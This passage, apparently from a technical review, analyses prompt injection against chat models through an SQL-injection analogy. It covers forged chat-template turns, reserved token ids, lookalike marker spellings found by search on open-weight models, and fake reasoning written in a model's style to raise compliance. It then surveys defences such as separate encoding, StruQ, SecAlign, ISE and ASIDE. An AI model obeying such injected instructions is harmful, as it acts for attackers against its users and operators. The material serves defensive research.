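
With reserved ids, the attack almost always worked in both studies, but its success rate without them differed. In Yang and colleagues' test, it already succeeded 99.7% of the time without reserved ids, so adding them could raise the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, however strongly they affected the model. Because of this ceiling effect, the test can't show how much the ids would have contributed if the attack had worked less often without them.

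Their follow-up results support this reading. When they repeated the test with a different instruction, presented as a request for verification, the plain version was more persuasive and succeeded 85.0% of the time on average. The ids then seemed to lower the success rate by 1.2 points, which would mean that they slightly hindered the attacker.

They also added one sentence to the system message, saying that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. On Llama, the plain instruction then succeeded only 3.7% of the time. The forged turn succeeded 50.0% of the time with ordinary tokens and 98.3% with reserved ids. The same subtractions now give:

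- Text of the markers: 50.0 − 3.7 = 46.3 points
- Reserved ids: 98.3 − 50.0 = 48.3 points

One sentence raised the apparent value of the ids from 0.3 to 48.3 points, not far from Zhan and colleagues' figure. The 7.1-point average therefore mostly reflects a test in which the models would obey almost anything, and quoting it as the general value of a reserved id would be a mistake.

Where the attacker's text sits probably matters too. Yang and colleagues put it in a user message, and models are meant to obey their users. Even if separation breaks the forged boundary, the instruction still comes from the user. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which has little authority, so the attacker needs the forged boundary to escape it. The extra sentence in the system message gives the user message less authority, making it more like a tool result.

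This would also explain why two tests of forged system turns on Llama seem to contradict each other. Separation raised the forged turns' success rate from 25.7% to 90.9% in Yang and colleagues' test, while splitting the markers lowered it from 98.2% to 39.7% in Zhan and colleagues' test. Neither team tested this explanation, and the studies' different definitions of success may also contribute to the difference.

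### What one defensive sentence changes

The sentence's effect varied between models. The table shows the percentage success rates of the forged user turn with the sentence present, and of the plain instruction and the lookalike for comparison.

| Model | Plain, no defence | Lookalike, no defence | Forged, no defence | Forged, deletion | Forged, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
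| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 45.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.0 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 66.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.3 to 100 in every column | | | | |

On Gemma, the sentence alone stopped nearly every attack, so another defence could add little. GPT-OSS ignored it. With the sentence, Llama and Ministral disregarded a plain instruction but still followed a forged turn almost every time. A developer who tested the sentence only against plain instructions would have thought these two models were safe. Separation lowered the forged turn's success rate by 48 points on Llama and by 76 on Ministral.

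Averaged over the five models, the forged turn succeeded about 42% of the time after deletion and 43% with separation. The lookalike also averaged 43%. So, on average, deletion loses the advantage it had without the sentence, although on Ministral it still worked much better than separation against exact markers.

On Qwen3.8, separation did little against the forged user turn but reduced the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%. Deletion reduced that rate only to 51.0%. Escaping reduced it to 3.0% but altered the text.

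Separation would therefore work better when combined with an instruction to treat untrusted text as data. Yang and colleagues tested only one wording of this instruction, and the GPT-OSS results show that it has no effect on some models.

### Other ceilings, and a floor

Rashidi ran into the same difficulty when testing HTML escaping. The models received all the markers as ordinary text, so these trials test only a marker's appearance, not its token ID. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injected instruction in 96% of trials even without any markers. Escaping the Llama 3 markers could not help, and the attack succeeded in 100% of trials with or without escaping. On GPT-4o mini, which followed injected instructions less often, the same escaping reduced the success rate from 56% to 12%.

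Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the instruction in any format, so escaping had nothing to prevent. Someone who tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5 would conclude that escaping Llama 3 markers was useless, which is wrong for GPT-4o mini. A test of a defence is informative only if the attack sometimes works and sometimes fails without the defence.

### A null result on Qwen3-8B

In an earlier experiment, the reserved ids made almost no difference. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, studied Qwen3-8B on cases where their own attack had succeeded and a plain injection had failed. When they split each marker into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text structured like tags, not on particular special tokens.

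Zhan and colleagues tried the same kind of splitting on their own cases. For direct harm on Qwen3-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 54.2 points compared with a matched control. Ordinary encoding lowered it by only 8.1 points, so on this model it matters how the encoder splits the marker. They then measured a probability, as Deng and colleagues had, on 209 of the cases that met similar conditions. It fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%, despite the large drop in successful attacks.

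When Zhan and colleagues applied both of Deng and colleagues' conditions to their main experiment, the gap on Qwen3-8B grew from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so selecting cases where the attack had already succeeded does not explain the null result.

They instead attribute the small change to a ceiling effect, because the probability was above 99% in every Qwen3-8B case and so had no room to fall. That wording is slightly confusing, since a probability of 99.998% could in principle fall a long way, but a probability so close to 100% barely moves even when the model's preference weakens considerably. The average chance of the model naming some other tool rose 70-fold, from 0.002% to 0.140%, which is only 0.14 percentage points. On Llama, where the probability started at 95.52%, it fell to 55.72%.

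The measurement may also miss another way attacks can fail. Zhan and colleagues supplied the beginning of a tool call and checked which of the available tools the model would name next. In an actual run, the model can think first and decide not to call a tool, and a measurement that starts in the middle of a call cannot detect that decision.

Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of the token that opens the tool call, so the reconstruction may not match it exactly. The reconstruction still shows that such a measure can miss a large effect, which is a good reason not to treat the null result as evidence that reserved ids are unimportant, even on Qwen3-8B.

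### Text and reasoning on Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B still differs from the other models. With ordinary encoding, the split template succeeded in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4% for plain role labels, so the text of the markers gave the attacker most of the advantage. Zhan and colleagues checked this by changing the case of one letter in each split marker. The change lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on the other models, except Llama, where the rate rose slightly. Qwen3-8B evidently responds to the exact spelling of its markers even when they are split.

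How much the ids helped the attacker also depended on how the forged conversation was written. On Qwen3-8B, every encoding succeeded about 94% of the time with one alternative version, so there was no gap, while another version had a gap of 18.8 points. On Llama, the gap stayed between 55 and 62 points for all three versions. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points for direct harm with the original version.

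Reasoning turned out to be a large part of the explanation. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and an operator can turn this off. When Zhan and colleagues ran the two settings side by side on direct harm, the success rates were:

| Encoding | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Split | 74.7 | 35.7 |
| Δ, in points | 8.8 | 49.8 |

With reserved ids, the attack worked equally well whether or not the model could reason, but without them, turning reasoning off cut its success by more than half. Most of that loss came from replies with no tool call, which rose from 25% to 64%. For data theft, the gap between reasoning on and off grew from 0.4 points with reserved ids to 26.2 points without them.

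Zhan and colleagues argue that a reserved marker directly signals a new turn because, during training, it appears only at real boundaries. Without that marker, the model has to infer from the text that a turn has started. It often does this in its reasoning, and that reasoning makes the attack more successful.

The same pattern appeared on Qwen3-32B, where turning off reasoning increased the gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap moved by only 2 to 4 points. The split attack succeeded 12% of the time on that model with reasoning on, so its success rate had little room to fall.

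### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent counts an attack as successful once the model outputs a call to the attacker's tool. AgentDojo also requires the tools to run and achieve the attacker's goal. On 409 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo, removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B.

These gaps look small partly because the attacks seldom succeeded even in the Matched version. On the banking tasks, attacks on Llama succeeded 19.1% of the time in the Matched version and 6.7% in the Split version. That is a difference of only 12.4 points, but separation stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. On the travel tasks, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 30.2% to 4.7%.

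Zhan and colleagues also built an attack entirely from tool markers that `split_special_tokens` does not cover. Removing the reserved ids from these markers lowered the attack's success rate on InjecAgent by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have them. This adds evidence from other models for Yang and colleagues' finding about forged tool results, which was based almost entirely on Qwen3.8.

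Zhan and colleagues did not test deletion, but their Plain version, an instruction with role names in ordinary words, resembles what deletion would leave. On Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.5, Plain was less successful than Split for both kinds of attack, which suggests that deletion would protect these two models better than separation if the attacker used exact markers. On Llama and Seed-OSS, Plain was more successful than Split. But an attacker who knew about the filter would not use exact markers. On Qwen3-8B, a lookalike that the filter would miss succeeded in 39.6% of direct-harm cases, almost twice the rate for Plain. Separation has a similar weakness, because attackers who searched for other spellings regained most of the success they had lost to it.

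## How far the SQL guarantee carries over to an embedding space

Separate encoding guarantees that typed text never produces a reserved id. But the model uses an id only to look up an embedding vector, and then computes on vectors alone. How well the guarantee protects the model therefore depends on what the network does with the other vectors an attacker can still send.

### Exact comparison and resemblance

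A database's parser compares symbols exactly, so a word one letter away from the keyword DELETE is no closer to deleting anything than a random word. Each layer of a neural network instead multiplies the numbers in a vector by learned weights and adds up the results, so two vectors with nearly the same numbers usually produce nearly the same output. A vector that resembles a marker's can therefore have some or all of the marker's effect.

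Imagine a database that executes DELETE but also responds to "remove", "erase" and various misspellings, more or less readily depending on how closely each one resembles the keyword. If its designers made it impossible for visitors to send the exact keyword, a visitor could still delete an account by writing "erase" in a comment. The designers could ban "erase" too, but they would then have to find every other word that might work, and no manual would list those words because they would depend on how the database happened to learn its keywords. Sending the comment as a bound value would help only if the database also stopped executing commands it found in bound values.

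### Replacing the marker's vector

Zhan and colleagues tested how far a chat model resembles this imaginary database. In their forged template with its reserved ids, they replaced only the vector at each marker's position. An attacker can't do this by typing, so the experiment measures how the model works. The table shows the attack's success rate, in per cent, on the 510 direct-harm cases of InjecAgent.

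| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Another special token's | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| A similar ordinary token's | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| Average of the marker's pieces | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| For comparison: marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama, the attack worked as well with an ordinary token's vector as with the marker's own, so it doesn't need the reserved id if something else supplies a suitable vector. Splitting the marker into pieces weakened the attack, and using the average of the pieces' vectors restored only about a third of the lost effectiveness.

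On Qwen3-8B, neither ordinary vector closed the gap. But the split marker already worked well on that model, so the gap was only about six points, which makes this result weaker evidence than the one from Llama.

On Qwen3-8B and Llama, the attack kept nearly all its strength with a different special token, even though neither substitute opens a turn. The substitute on Qwen3-8B normally marks the end of a document, and the one on Llama marks a call to a built-in tool. In SQL, swapping one keyword for another would change the command or make it invalid. These two models seem to respond to something that their special tokens have in common.

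Resemblance is also hard to measure from outside the model. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On Qwen3-8B, no ordinary token scores above 0.070 against the marker, so even the closest one is barely similar by this measure. Zhan and colleagues compared different ways of splitting a marker and found that ranking them by cosine similarity did not give the same order as ranking them by attack success. A developer therefore can't just set a similarity threshold and treat every vector below it as safe.

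The marker's power comes from training. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Before this training, reserved ids didn't help the attacker on any of the three models and slightly hurt on two. Afterwards they helped on all three. A special token gets its meaning from examples, which don't settle what similar vectors should mean, whereas SQL has a written definition of DELETE that excludes everything else.

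### An attacker who searches

Zhan and colleagues also tested their encoder against two attackers who altered the spelling of the markers. The first used six spellings fixed in advance. The second tried more than a hundred spellings for each model on a separate set of cases and kept the one that worked best. None of these spellings produced a reserved id. The table shows the best success rate, in per cent, for direct harm.

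| Model | No defence | Separation, fixed spellings | Separation, after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

Separation lowered the attacker's best success rate by 10.8 to 51.8 percentage points against the fixed spellings, but by only 1.6 to 12.2 points against the search. On Llama, spellings that still looked like the marker succeeded in no more than 59% of the preliminary cases, so the text that reached 92.2% did not depend on looking like a template. A filter that searched for marker-like strings would probably miss it.

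This search was small, and anyone can run a similar one on their own computer because the models are open-weight. David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But if the attacker practises on a downloaded copy, the operator won't see those failures. A company that keeps its model private has an advantage because outsiders have to experiment on its servers, but Zhan and colleagues did not study such services.

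Searching gains an attacker nothing against a correctly bound SQL value.

### Speakers recognised by style and position

A model can also misidentify the speaker when the text contains nothing like a marker. Ye and colleagues studied this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. They trained the probes to tell apart five roles: system message, user message, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its reply. Each passage of web text in the training data appeared in all five roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the role tags.

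They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The probes had learned from tags alone but also responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in the same way. Across four models, real users' text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was tagged as a tool result.

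These scores also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. Only the text introducing the command varied, and some versions stated that the user had written it. The attack's success rate rose from 2% when the model represented the command least like user text to 70% when it represented the command most like user text. This doesn't fully establish the cause, since an introduction could make the command both sound like the user's and seem more persuasive. The scores still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each introduction claimed.

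Their evidence that style matters is stronger, because they changed the style and kept the argument. They added fake reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests in user messages. This raised compliance in six models from at most 4% to about 60%. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to remove that style, compliance fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%.

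Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides tags, which seems to conflict with the large effect that reserved ids had in the same-text experiments. Both findings could hold if markers and style contribute to the same internal signal about who is speaking. A forged marker would then add most when the text's style does not already strongly signal the forged role.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate instruction. The trained model resisted many attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them.

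Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this but exposed another shortcut, in which the model treated the text nearest the beginning as the developer's instructions. In one test it resisted every attack, but when the researchers put some general remarks before the main instruction, it resisted fewer than half. Changing only the position numbers, which tell the model where each token is, had the same kind of effect, so the remarks' meaning was not the cause.

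Wang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the markers by training their vectors further, but resistance rose only from 33% to 35% on a set of attempts to extract the system prompt. Leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user message raised resistance to 62% on those attempts. The gap helped much less against attempts to gain unauthorised access, raising resistance from 33% to 37%.

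### The four conditions applied to a chat model

Parameterised queries depend on a separate channel for values, an exact grammar, a server that never executes those values, and an application that needs them only as data.

Separate encoding keeps message text apart from control tokens only during tokenization. The tokens then join one sequence, from which the model has to infer who is speaking. In a parameterized query, PostgreSQL receives the length of each value before the value itself, whereas a standard chat model has to infer where a tool result ends from tokens in the sequence, and it may give more weight to other cues than to the tokens that mark the boundary. Models that receive a role label with every token are a partial exception.

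The chat template has an exact grammar, so a short program could use it to identify the speaker without error. The model instead relies on what it learned in training, which in the experiments on style and position was often a different rule.

The third condition fails because of attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. At each position, the model adds up vectors from the text so far, giving each a weight. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, divide this sum by origin:

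new vector = Σ (trusted *j*) *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ (untrusted *j*) *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from position *j* and *α*ⱼ is its weight. The model uses the weighted sum both to write its answer and to decide whether to call a tool. Setting the weights of all untrusted positions to zero would stop an attacker completely, but the model could no longer summarise a web page or answer a question about an email. A database, by contrast, can check a password without the password changing what the check does.

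Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the application. A program that sorts reviews into positive and negative needs the text only as data, but the assistant that adds meetings from emails to a calendar needs the email to affect what it does. Separation alone can't protect that assistant, just as it can't protect a database program that runs queries written by analysts.

### The argument from next-token prediction

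David C bases his case against the SQL comparison mainly on the third condition. Good fixes for SQL injection and similar faults enforce a distinction that the software already makes. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory with their purpose. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to rank instructions, or marking some of its input as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

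David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model, only reduce how often it goes wrong and how much harm results.

Next-token prediction does not by itself rule out separation, though. A processor only runs machine instructions, yet the databases that run on it keep commands apart from values because programmers wrote them that way. Training could in principle produce a network that reliably treats labelled text differently. It already does so to some extent, since changing only the ids of a forged marker changed some models' behaviour by more than 50 points. The more important difference is that a programmer can read a database's code and show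 that no value will ever become a command, while developers have no comparable way to check a trained chat model. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, but he does not say that doing so is impossible.

### An impossibility theorem

Pant and colleagues do say that nobody could, at least for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same vectors. Their proof starts with a guessing problem. Somebody sees one vector *Z* from inside the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. Even with unlimited computing power, the lowest possible error rate is

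error = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If trusted text produces vector *z* with probability *P*(*z*) and untrusted text produces it with probability *Q*(*z*), then

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|,

where the sum covers every possible vector. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text produce each vector equally often, and the guesser can then do no better than toss a coin. It is 1 if they never produce the same vector, and the guesser then never has to be wrong.

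Suppose there are only two possible vectors, A and B. Trusted text produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and untrusted text does the reverse. Then:

- TV = ½(|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8
- error = ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.1

The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B, which is wrong one time in ten. But an attacker can choose what to write. If every attack produces A, TV falls to ½(|0.9 − 1| + |0.1 − 0|) = 0.1 and the error rises to 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Pant and colleagues extend their formula to such attackers.

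In the rest of the proof, Pant and colleagues require that the model's decisions, such as refusing a request or allowing a tool call, depend only on what the untrusted text means. Rewording the text or writing it in an unusual encoding should not change them. Untrusted text reaches these decisions through the attention sum, and training covers only a finite number of the endless forms the same content can take. They conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee the requirement for every input.

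### Whether trusted and untrusted vectors overlap

The theorem applies only if the error in the guessing problem is above zero, which means that trusted and untrusted text must sometimes produce the same vector. Single tokens clearly do, because the word "the" has the same embedding vector whoever writes it. Across three tokenizers, Pant and colleagues found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages.

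However, the model can use context to judge where a word came from. After the first layers, the vector for "the" also reflects the text before it, including the special tokens. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that these later vectors overlap between users' text and instructions. They argue that otherwise a model could not process both in the same space. That doesn't follow, since two vectors could differ in a few numbers that record the speaker and agree in all the others.

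A theorem about language models in general supports the opposite conclusion. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one when training starts from random weights, as it normally does. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. The vector at any point therefore identifies the whole text up to that point.

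The difficulty of the guessing problem depends on the tokenizer. With default settings, a tool result followed by a genuine user message can have the same ids as a single tool result that contains a forged one. The model then computes identical vectors for both, so the overlap is certain. With separate encoding, the ids must differ, because every reserved id comes from the server. The ids up to any token then determine its role, and each vector corresponds to only one such sequence of ids. If the application has labelled its text correctly, trusted and untrusted text therefore never share a vector, so TV is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0.

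This removes the assumption in theory, but it doesn't make a model safe. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem for exact real numbers, whereas, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, actual models store numbers with limited precision. More importantly, a vector can contain information that the model doesn't use. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt by testing possible tokens at each position until one matches. A chat model does no such search before it acts. It responds to whatever its weights pick out, which the probes found was largely style. The theorem therefore predicts the right failure but may be wrong about the cause, since the vectors can fully record where the text came from while the model gives that information too little weight.

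Pant and colleagues also used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference between 300 system prompts and 300 user messages inside Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret these values as substantial overlap. But two sets of vectors that share no members can still be close together and score low on this statistic, so it can't show that TV is below 1. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, and the measurement doesn't separate these differences from the effect of the role.

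### What the rest of the proof establishes

The argument about finite training is a sound warning that a model that resists every attack in a test may still fail on the next one. A finite set of tests can neither confirm nor rule out the proof's stronger conclusion, that the model does fail on some untested input. A network that refused every request would meet the requirement but be useless, so a full impossibility result would have to state how useful the model must remain.

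The requirement that an agent's decisions depend only on meaning also fits prompt injection loosely. An agent that obeyed every instruction in every email, however the sender phrased it, would meet the requirement. An agent that understood a meeting invitation in plain English but not in an obscure encoding would violate it, although no attacker had gained anything.

The theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) does require filters to be useful. It covers filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Such a filter must leave safe prompts unchanged and must rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. As a safe prompt gradually becomes unsafe, the filter can't suddenly start making large changes at the danger threshold, because it leaves the safe prompts just below the threshold unchanged. It therefore lets some prompt at the threshold through unchanged.

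Text is discrete, and the theorem doesn't cover filters whose behavior changes abruptly, such as a list of forbidden strings. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues have a simpler result that applies to such lists. If a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, which loses information. StruQ's deletion of markers is an example. Separate encoding loses no information, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's output will be safe.

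### Labels set by the server

Pant and colleagues argue that special tokens don't already solve the problem, because an attacker can include the same tokens in untrusted text. Their objection applies to default tokenizers but not to an encoder that can't output reserved ids. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states more exactly that any separation a model infers from content is forgeable in principle. A reserved id that only the server can write is not content in this sense, but the model may still infer the speaker from content.

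According to Pant and colleagues, their theorem doesn't cover a label that users can't write and that stays unchanged through every layer. Such a label removes the need to guess where text came from, since anyone who can read the label knows the origin. It doesn't obviously solve the other problems, because untrusted text still enters the attention sum, and training still has to teach the model what to do about the label from a finite number of examples. They make the same point about position numbers, arguing that even perfect knowledge of where the text came from would not stop it from influencing the model's decisions.

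To avoid the problem completely, a system has to keep untrusted text from reaching the decision. Pant and colleagues list designs that do this, including separate networks for trusted and untrusted text and a program outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow. A label gives the model reliable information about the text's source, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

### The value of an imperfect separation

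Willison rejected any database defence that works only 99% of the time. That was reasonable because a complete defence existed and took little effort to use, so nobody had to accept an incomplete one. No defence within a chat model is known to be complete, so an operator has to compare separation with having none. Pant and colleagues accept that imperfect defences are still valuable in combination. David C recommends methods that make injection harder, such as marking which parts of the input are data, and tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop injection.

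How much an imperfect defence helps depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate on Llama from 19.1% to 6.7%. Over ten attempts, these rates would give:

- with reserved ids: 1 − 0.809¹⁰ ≈ 88%
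- without them: 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Real attempts are not independent, because an email that fails once will often fail again. The calculation still shows why separation helps much more against an attacker who sends one message than against one who can send many. An attacker who also searches for better spellings would reduce the benefit further.

Separation has little downside, and it also makes further training worthwhile. With default encoding, the model receives the same numbers for a perfect forgery and a genuine turn, so no training can teach it to tell them apart. Separate encoding makes the numbers differ, and developers can train the model to respond to that difference.

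## Role labels inside the model

Researchers have tried two ways of teaching a model to treat text according to its source. Some train an ordinary model to ignore instructions in a marked data section. Others also change the network so that every token's vector includes a role label set by the serving software.

### Training on a marked data section

StruQ's filter is only half of the system. Chen and colleagues also train the model, because ordinary instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out requests, rewards it for following instructions wherever they appear. They start from a public collection of examples. Each has an instruction and a good answer, and some also have data to work on. Then they build the training set as follows:

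1. Half of the examples stay as they are, to keep the model useful.
2. In a quarter of them, an instruction from another example goes at the end of the data.
3. In the remaining quarter, a made-up answer and imitation separators come before the added instruction, as if the original task were over and a new one had begun.

Examples with no data stay unchanged because there is nowhere to plant an instruction. The correct answer is always a response to the instruction in the prompt section, regardless of any instructions in the data. The added instructions are ordinary requests, so their content doesn't distinguish them from legitimate ones.

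StruQ's separators are new reserved tokens, and the training is too short for the model to learn their vectors from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore initialize each one with the vector of the ordinary text it replaces, such as the word "instruction". A genuine separator and a plain-text imitation start with the same vectors, and training has to make them different.

In tests on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time after this training. Without it, the best of them succeeded 96% of the time. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated attacks succeeded more often. Tree-of-Attacks, which uses a second language model to write and revise the injected text, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose a string to add, succeeded 58%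 of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

Chen and colleagues think the automated attacks worked by tailoring each injection to the task. The training examples combined instructions at random, so few of them contained an injection that seemed to be part of the task.

### Rewarding the right answer over the wrong one

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the marked data section but also shows the model what not to do. Each training example has an input with an injected instruction, a secure answer that ignores the injection, and an insecure answer that obeys it. The training method, direct preference optimisation, reduces this loss:

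loss = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(secure) / *π*₀(secure) ) − log( *π*(insecure) / *π*₀(insecure) ) ] )

Here *π* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before training, *β* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start *π* equals *π*₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.69. If training makes the secure answer twice as likely and the insecure answer half as likely, then with *β* = 1 the bracket is log 2 + log 2 = log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

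*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied this recipe to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and found that it made the model much worse as an agent. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model sometimes returned an empty reply. Wang and colleagues had found a similar reliance on position when they trained a smaller Llama model to separate roles.

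Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also takes the secure and insecure answers from the model's own earlier output, so training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B as percentages.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
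| Web-navigation tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Attack success, GCG | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign's perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because a model that completes only 6% of its tasks rarely does anything an attacker could use. Meta-SecAlign completed more tasks than the undefended Llama, which is unusual. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and training happened to fix this. On the three other models tested, task completion fell by one to two points.

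When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. The training therefore did not simply make the model avoid text that looks like an instruction.

Meta-SecAlign assumes that untrusted text cannot break out of its message and become a message of another type. The audits of popular tokenizers showed that default settings don't ensure this, so an operator needs separate encoding or a complete filter for the assumption to hold. Even when it held, GCG succeeded almost half the time, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved.

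### A label in every vector

In these systems, only a few separator tokens show which text is data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade over a long document, such as a novel that the model has to summarise. Their method, ISE, marks every token instead. The application gives each token a role number: 0 for the system message, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each role and adds it to the token's usual vector:

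input vector = token vector + role vector

If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the four role vectors add only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions. Wu and colleagues report that the share of attacks resisted rose by up to 15.75% on a benchmark of indirect injections and by up to 18.68% on one that also covered attacks by users.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

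(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁)

Imagine a model whose vectors have only two numbers, in which the word "delete" has the vector (3, 1). In an instruction, the model receives (3, 1). In an email labelled as data, it receives (−1, 3). The rotation has three useful properties:

- The length stays the same, since 3² + 1² and (−1)² + 3² are both 10.
- The two versions are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0.
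- Relations between data words survive. If "remove" has the vector (2, 2), its product with "delete" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. After rotation the vectors are (−2, 2) and (−1, 3), and the product is (−2) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 8.

Adding a role vector may separate the two versions much less than ASIDE's rotation does. If the role vector for data were (1, −1), "delete" would become (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original (3, 1). Training could learn a larger role vector, but ASIDE's 90-degree rotation is fixed from the start and adds no parameters.

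An attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing. The application determines which text is data, and the software rotates every token in that text, including any reserved token that a default tokenizer has let through. A forged marker in an email therefore has a different vector from a genuine one, even though both have the same token ID.

### How well the rotation works

Zverev and colleagues trained six models on 51,800 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with an ordinary model that had reserved markers around the data and a sentence explaining which part was data. On BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, ASIDE reduced the average success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% for attacks hidden in text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for attacks hidden in code. On StruQ's handwritten attacks, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1% when the injection was at the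 end of the data and from 45% to 36% when it was at both ends.

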